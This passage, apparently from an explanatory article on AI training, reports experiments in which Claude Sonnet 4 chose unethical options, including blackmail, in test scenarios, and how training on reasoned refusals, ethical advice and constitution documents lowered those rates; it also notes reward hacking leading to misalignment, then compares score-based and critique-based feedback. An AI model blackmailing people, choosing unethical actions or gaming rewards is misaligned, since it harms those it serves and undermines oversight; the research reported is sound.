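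Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests. The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had declined the unethical option. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as one to value transparency and established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The model declined the unethical option in all of these transcripts too, but it discussed its values and explained its choice more fully. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

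This experiment compares two kinds of training text. The model imitated both, and neither run used scores as rewards, so the experiment isn't evidence that written reasons work better than scores. The version that came closest to testing scores selected transcripts using Anthropic's preference model, the reward model from its ordinary training. That version did worse than the one that reached 15%. The researchers think this preference model judged such situations poorly, which would be a problem with that model rather than with scoring in general.

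The reasons may not be the only cause of the difference, because the extra instruction could also have changed the tone of the responses or made the model more cautious in general. The number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference, because the results were similar when every set had exactly 8,000.

A second dataset makes the explanation more convincing. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the transcripts contain no example of an AI resisting temptation. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind, with a rate of about 1%. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so the quality of the advice mattered a lot even though the tests didn't involve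 giving advice.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know exactly which features of the stories matter. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where the rewards encourage it. That caution fits *Shallow Beliefs*, where synthetic documents didn't prevent the misalignment that came with reward hacking.

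### When to use a score, a critique or both

Even the methods that learn from written feedback rely on scores. Critique-GRPO needs a reward to tell good revisions from bad ones. The feedback-conditional policy uses no reward in its updates, but Luo's team limited the first stage to questions with both correct and incorrect answers, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which feedback counted as praise.

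Scores are also much easier to check. A developer can calculate how well two raters' scores agree, subtract a judge's offset, or average ten judges. Ten critiques can't be averaged in the same way, and if two critics name different faults, both may be right. Written feedback also takes people longer to give, and casual comments are less useful than careful ones. The feedback-conditional policy averaged 32.8% in maths with GPT-5-nano's imitations of ordinary users' remarks, and 35.3% with feedback in the style of a professional reviewer. Both beat the starting model's 27.0%, so the comments that users already leave may still be worth collecting.

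A score is enough when the policy sometimes succeeds and the evaluator can reliably tell which answers are better. Training can then reinforce the better answers, and a critique would mostly describe what the policy can already do. A score also suits qualities that raters can't put into words.

A critique is worth writing when every attempt at a question fails for a reason that someone can name. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts on 29% of its 4,000 training questions. Critiquing only those failed attempts would take about 4,650 critiques, compared with 16,000 for every attempt on every question. A critique without a score makes sense mainly when a developer will read it, for instance to find out what to change in a prompt or a checklist.

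For open-ended answers, the most sensible design uses both scores and written critiques, but keeps the critiques from influencing how revisions are scored. One judge scores every answer and writes critiques of the worst groups, and the policy revises those answers. A second judge scores each original and its revision without having read the critiques or knowing which answer is which. Otherwise, a revision could earn a high score for following the critique even if the critique was wrong.
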